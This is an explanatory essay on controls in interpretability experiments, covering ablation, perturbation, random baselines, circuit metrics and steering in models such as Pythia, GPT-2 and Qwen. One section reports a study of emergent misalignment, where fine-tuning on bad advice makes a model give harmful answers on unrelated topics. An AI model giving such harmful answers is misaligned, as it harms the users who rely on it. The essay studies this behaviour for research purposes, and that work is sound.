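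Researchers can use the same approach with sparse autoencoder features. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, asked whether a language model relies on the same features when it answers a question directly and when it first writes out its reasoning. They removed the features active in both cases while the model answered directly, and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Removing features active in only one case had almost no effect, whether they were matched to the shared features by number or by the length of the vector subtracted.

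Removing the shared features did only slightly less damage than removing the same number of the most strongly active features. The shared features may therefore matter because they are strongly active. The main evidence against this is the length-matched control, which works only if the unshared features are strong enough to reach the same length. Wang and colleagues also removed unshared features along with the shared ones and found hardly any further effect, which they take to show that the shared set is complete. But the effect would also be small if removing the shared features had already eliminated most of the answer's probability.

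### When the positive control fails

A positive control is most useful when the main result is negative. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of sparse autoencoder features at two layers in each of two Pythia language models. The researchers labelled each feature with the next token that was most overrepresented when the feature was active. They subtracted the feature's contribution and checked whether the loss rose more on that token than on other tokens.

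Of 405 features, 45 percent passed, compared with 0.5 percent of control features that were active about as often and as strongly but had different labels. This difference shows that the labels carry information, but the other 55 percent may have failed either because they lacked the effect or because the test missed it.

To find out, the researchers removed the direction along which the labelled token's logit rises fastest, which ought to hurt that token in particular.

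| Model and layer | Positive controls detected | Controls with the wrong effect | Features that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% | 24% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% | 58% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% | 42% |

The test works in the smaller model, so most of the features that failed there probably have no effect large enough for it to detect. In layer 8 of the larger model, the positive control usually hurt other tokens more than the labelled one. But 42 percent of the ordinary features passed in that layer, so the test can evidently detect effects there, and the problem is probably the control. Removing a direction lowers a logit only if the activation has a positive component along it. If the component is negative, removal raises the logit, even though the logit is highly sensitive to that direction. Pushing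 the activation along the direction would have been a safer positive control for sensitivity, but it would not have tested the removal procedure.

### One random draw is not enough

A single random control can be unrepresentative of the many possible ones. Xu found an example in a task where a model sees a random token A followed by B, later sees A again, and has to predict B. In Pythia 1B, removing the 11 heads most clearly involved lowered accuracy from 4.05 percent to zero. Removing a random set of heads, with the same number from each layer, raised accuracy to 36.05 percent.

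Xu then drew eight more random sets for this model and for two others.

| Model | Intact | First random set | Mean of eight more | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% to 28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% to 15.60% |

Xu looked for a mechanism by which the other heads in these layers suppress the task, but could not find a consistent one. The first set alone might have led a reader to conclude that these heads do suppress the task and that removing them lets the model perform it. Without the highest of the eight draws, the mean falls from 8.02 percent to 5.1 percent, close to the intact model's accuracy.

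An unlucky draw can also hide a real effect. The most damaging of the eight sets left an accuracy of 0.65 percent, so a researcher who had drawn only that set would have concluded that the chosen heads were hardly more important than random ones.

Xu recommends at least five draws when the control has a large or surprising effect, and considers one enough when the effect is small. But a single draw cannot show whether a small effect is typical. Five draws are enough to notice a wide spread, but they are weak evidence that a component is special. If the chosen component were no different from the random ones, it would do more damage than all n of them with probability 1/(n + 1). This probability is 17 percent with five draws and falls to 5 percent with 19.

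### A worked case: the persona subspace

Fine-tuning a language model on bad advice in one field, such as medicine or finance, can make it give harmful answers to questions on any topic. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether this effect depends on how the model represents the kind of person who is speaking.

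Nadaf ran the same responses through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the responses were identical, the difference between the activations reflects the description. The main directions of this difference defined a subspace of rank 4 or less at each of three middle layers. Nadaf fixed these subspaces before training any of the fine-tuned models in the experiment, so they could not have been chosen by looking at what fine-tuning changed.

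In the main experiment, Nadaf projected the subspaces out of the residual stream at every step of fine-tuning and switched the projection off before testing. In other experiments, Nadaf removed the subspaces only while an already fine-tuned model was generating text, or pushed the original model's activations along the main direction in each subspace. A separate language model judged the answers.

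| Intervention | Misaligned answers | With a random control |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 27.7% | – |
| Removal throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removal while the fine-tuned model writes | 36% fewer | 1.6% more |
| Push on the original model, no fine-tuning | 45.4% | 0.0% |

The share of misaligned answers rose steadily as the perturbation grew, from zero when it was a tenth of the activation's typical length to 45.4 percent when it was three tenths. At half the typical length, fewer than 5 percent of the answers were still coherent.

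These effects are large, and the random controls rule out the simplest objections. Removing four random dimensions at these layers does not prevent misalignment, and a push of the same length in a random direction does not cause it. The null result for random removal is also fairly precise, since the change in the rate of misaligned answers was somewhere between a 7.6 percent reduction and a 7.0 percent increase relative to fine-tuning alone.

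The random subspace had the same rank as the persona subspace but held a much smaller share of the activation. Nadaf concedes that the comparison therefore does not distinguish the persona subspace from any other that the model uses heavily. Nadaf also used only one random subspace and repeated the fine-tuning three times with it, which measures variation between training runs but not between subspaces. The subspaces for writing style and topic, which Nadaf extracted by the same method, would be natural controls because the model uses them too. Pushing activations along a style direction would also be a fairer test than pushing them in a random direction, since networks respond less to isotropic random directions than to almost any others.

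Nadaf directly tested one alternative explanation, that removing the persona subspace worked by disturbing the model's usual role as an assistant. This was plausible because the subspace overlaps with a direction associated with that role. Nadaf took the overlap out of the subspace and repeated the fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers was still zero.

A harder problem is that the removal also eliminated the behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. The rate at which the model gave the bad advice it was trained to give, in the field it was trained on, fell from 90.2 percent without the removal to zero with it. Nadaf had decided beforehand that this rate should fall by no more than 5 points. The removal may have stopped the model from learning the bad advice at all, leaving nothing to spread to other questions. It may equally have removed something the model needs both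 to give bad advice in that field and to spread it to other questions. Testing the model with the projection still on would help, because the model may have learned the task in a form that works only without the subspace.

The unrelated task was inconclusive as a control. A model fine-tuned on harmless data under the same removal kept its task completely, but Nadaf points out that this result was inevitable. The task was scored by the same judgement of alignment as the main result, so anything that makes answers more aligned lowers the score for bad advice and raises it for good advice. An unrelated task needs its own score, such as accuracy on arithmetic.

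Removing the subspace during fine-tuning prevented misalignment, but removing it afterwards left about two thirds of the misaligned answers. The fine-tuned model can therefore give misaligned answers without the subspace at those three layers, at least when other layers can restore or replace what the projection deletes. The experiments support the claim that the subspace affects how misalignment forms and is enough to produce it, but they don't show that a misaligned model depends on it entirely.

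The 45.4 percent figure depends on how one counts the answers. It rises to 58.3 percent if one averages over individual answers instead of groups of related prompts and includes answers close to the field of the bad advice. Both calculations use the same 7,000 answers behind the dose curve.

### How much the settings matter

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices can change a result. They studied circuits, which are sets of components and connections thought to perform a task. A common test removes everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the full model's logit difference remains. The original researchers reported 87 percent for the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, but other reasonable versions of the test gave scores above 100 percent or below zero.

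Removing connections instead of whole components raised the score. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and removing components at every token gave lower scores than removing them only at the tokens where the circuit does not use them. The order of averaging also changed the score. If the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5, dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 90 percent, while averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 112.5 percent. Prompts on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero can produce percentages in the thousands.

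Some of this variation is legitimate, because different types of removal test different things. Miller and colleagues give an example from a tiny transformer whose workings were known because a compiler had produced its weights from a short program, without any training. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that test, but not under resampling, which replaces the positions with identical ones. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of removal to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tried found it perfectly. An earlier comparison had mixed the two types and concluded that the methods fell short.

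Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, extended this to many settings at once. He searched for the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, the kind of statement a company might have to file under European AI law. Mahale then calculated how often two randomly picked combinations gave different statements.

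| Choice held constant | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Measure of the effect | 59.4% |
| Method of removal | 70.1% |
| Method of searching for the circuit | 70.2% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Size of the circuit | 27.5% |

The most common conclusion, reached with 41 percent of the combinations, was that the behaviour is in early layers. The next most common, at 28 percent, was that it is in late layers. Agreeing on the removal method would have reduced disagreement by only 3 percentage points, while agreeing on the measure would have reduced it by about 14.

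Much of the 73.2 percent disagreement came from comparing circuits of very different sizes. Among circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to 27.5 percent, lower than the 42.3 percent for random circuits, so the searches find something consistent. Mahale also reports that 52 percent of the combinations produced no circuit. This happened far more often with some measures than with others, so the remaining combinations are not a balanced sample. All the results come from one model and one task.

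The small gain from fixing the removal method may also be misleading. Some removal methods borrow values from altered prompts, so they depend on how the prompts were altered. The combination of removal method and prompt alteration accounted for 79 percent of the variation in circuit size, and holding size constant reduced disagreement the most. Fixing both choices together might therefore reduce disagreement much more than fixing either one.

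Someone running a single removal experiment can repeat it with two replacement values and two measures, which takes four runs rather than thousands. If the conclusion changes between runs, it depends on the settings as much as on the network.

### Reading removal and perturbation together

Once both tests have fair controls, we can combine their results. In the table below, an effect is a change clearly larger than the controls produce. A perturbation can be noise, a rotation or a push.

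| Removal | Perturbation | Likely readings | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The network uses the component here, or both tests damage something else that shares it | Insert the value from another input and check that the output changes to match |
| Effect | No effect | The perturbation was too small or left the information readable, or the replacement value caused the damage | Increase the perturbation until it moves the activation as far as removal does, and repeat the removal with the mean |
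| No effect | Effect | The component hardly varies on real inputs, other components can replace it, or the perturbation created an unfamiliar state | Measure the natural variation, keep the perturbation within it, and remove likely backups together |
| No effect | No effect | The network does not use the component here, or neither test could detect that it does | Run a positive control, then retrain probes and look for the information at other tokens and layers |

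These interpretations follow from the difference between sensitivity and dependence. Before interpreting a disagreement between the two tests, it helps to work out how far and in which direction each intervention moved the activation, because this often explains part of the disagreement.

#### A language direction

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, looked for the direction that best separates English from Chinese in Qwen 3.5-2B. Given Chinese prompts, the model wrote 89 percent of its characters in Chinese. Pushing the activations towards English at layer 18 cut this share to 0.3 percent. Replacing the component along the direction with its average at early and middle layers hardly changed the output. This removal had a strong effect only at the last of the model's 24 layers, where it reduced the Chinese share to 17.6 percent.

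The control for steering was a random push of equal length. With a stronger push at layer 18, 0.1 percent of the output characters were Chinese when steering towards English, compared with 86.6 percent under the random push. In some larger Qwen models, random pushes also shifted the output noticeably towards English, so part of the apparent steering effect in those models may be a general tendency to fall back on English when their activations are disturbed.

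Srivastav concludes that the direction is causally useful but not strictly necessary, and is probably one part of a more distributed representation of language. This fits the results of Punglia and colleagues, who removed as many as ten directions and found that retrained probes could still identify the language.

But the two interventions also differed in size. Srivastav estimated the average from equal numbers of English and Chinese sentences, so it lies halfway between the two languages, and removal moves a typical Chinese activation halfway to English. The push that cut the Chinese share to 0.3 percent was twice the full distance, which is four times as far as the removal. It is not surprising that the model continued in Chinese after the removal, because an activation halfway between the languages is no closer to one than the other, and the rest of the prompt is still in Chinese. A push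 of half the distance would match the removal. If that push also did nothing at layer 18, the tests would no longer conflict, and the remaining question would be how far real activations vary along this direction.

The strong effect at the last layer needs a separate check because pushes in late layers often made the models repeat themselves or produce incoherent text. A low share of Chinese characters does not by itself show that the model was writing good English.

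#### Features that work when added but not when removed

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also includes a perturbation test on the 405 Pythia features. The researchers switched each feature on where it was normally inactive and checked whether the model predicted the labelled token better.

| | Switching on has the predicted effect | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Removal has the predicted effect | 162 | 21 |
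| It does not | 100 | 122 |

Of the 222 features that removal did not support, 100 had the effect predicted from their labels when the researchers switched them on. A researcher who used only removal would have dismissed these 100 features. The results of the two tests are still related, since 162 features passed both and only about 118 would have done so if the results were independent.

Redundancy would explain many of the 100, since several features may promote the same next token. The tests also use different inputs, since removing a feature has an effect only where it is active and switching it on has an effect only where it is inactive. If the model already predicts a feature's token with near certainty in the contexts where the feature is usually active, the feature can add little there.

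The evidence for the 100 features is weaker than for the 183 that passed the removal test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports no matched controls for the activation test, and the researchers had not planned it as their main measure. Activating some control features might also raise the probability of the labelled token. Running the test on the matched features from the removal experiment would show whether it does. Removing all the features that share a label would then show whether the network depends on them as a group.

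The results are least certain for the 30 percent of features that pass neither test. The positive controls suggest that removal would have detected many strong effects in the smaller model, but a feature may affect something other than the token it was named after.

### What a report must state

The type of removal alone takes six facts to describe, according to Miller and colleagues, who found that no two of seven earlier studies agreed on all of them. A reader who wants to judge or repeat an experiment needs the following:

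- the model, layers and tokens, and whether the intervention changes whole components, connections or a subspace
- how the researchers estimated the subspace, from which data, and its rank
- the replacement value and the dataset behind it, or the type of perturbation and how it varies between tokens and inputs
- how far the intervention moves the activation, relative to the activation's length and to its natural variation
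- what each control matches, the number of random draws, and the result of every draw
- the intact network's performance, the measure of the effect, the order of averaging, and an interval for every result, including null results
- results on an unrelated task with its own score, and on a positive control
- what retrained probes can still read after a removal, and whether the altered activations resemble real ones
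- which choices the researchers made before seeing the results, and what happened under the other settings they tried
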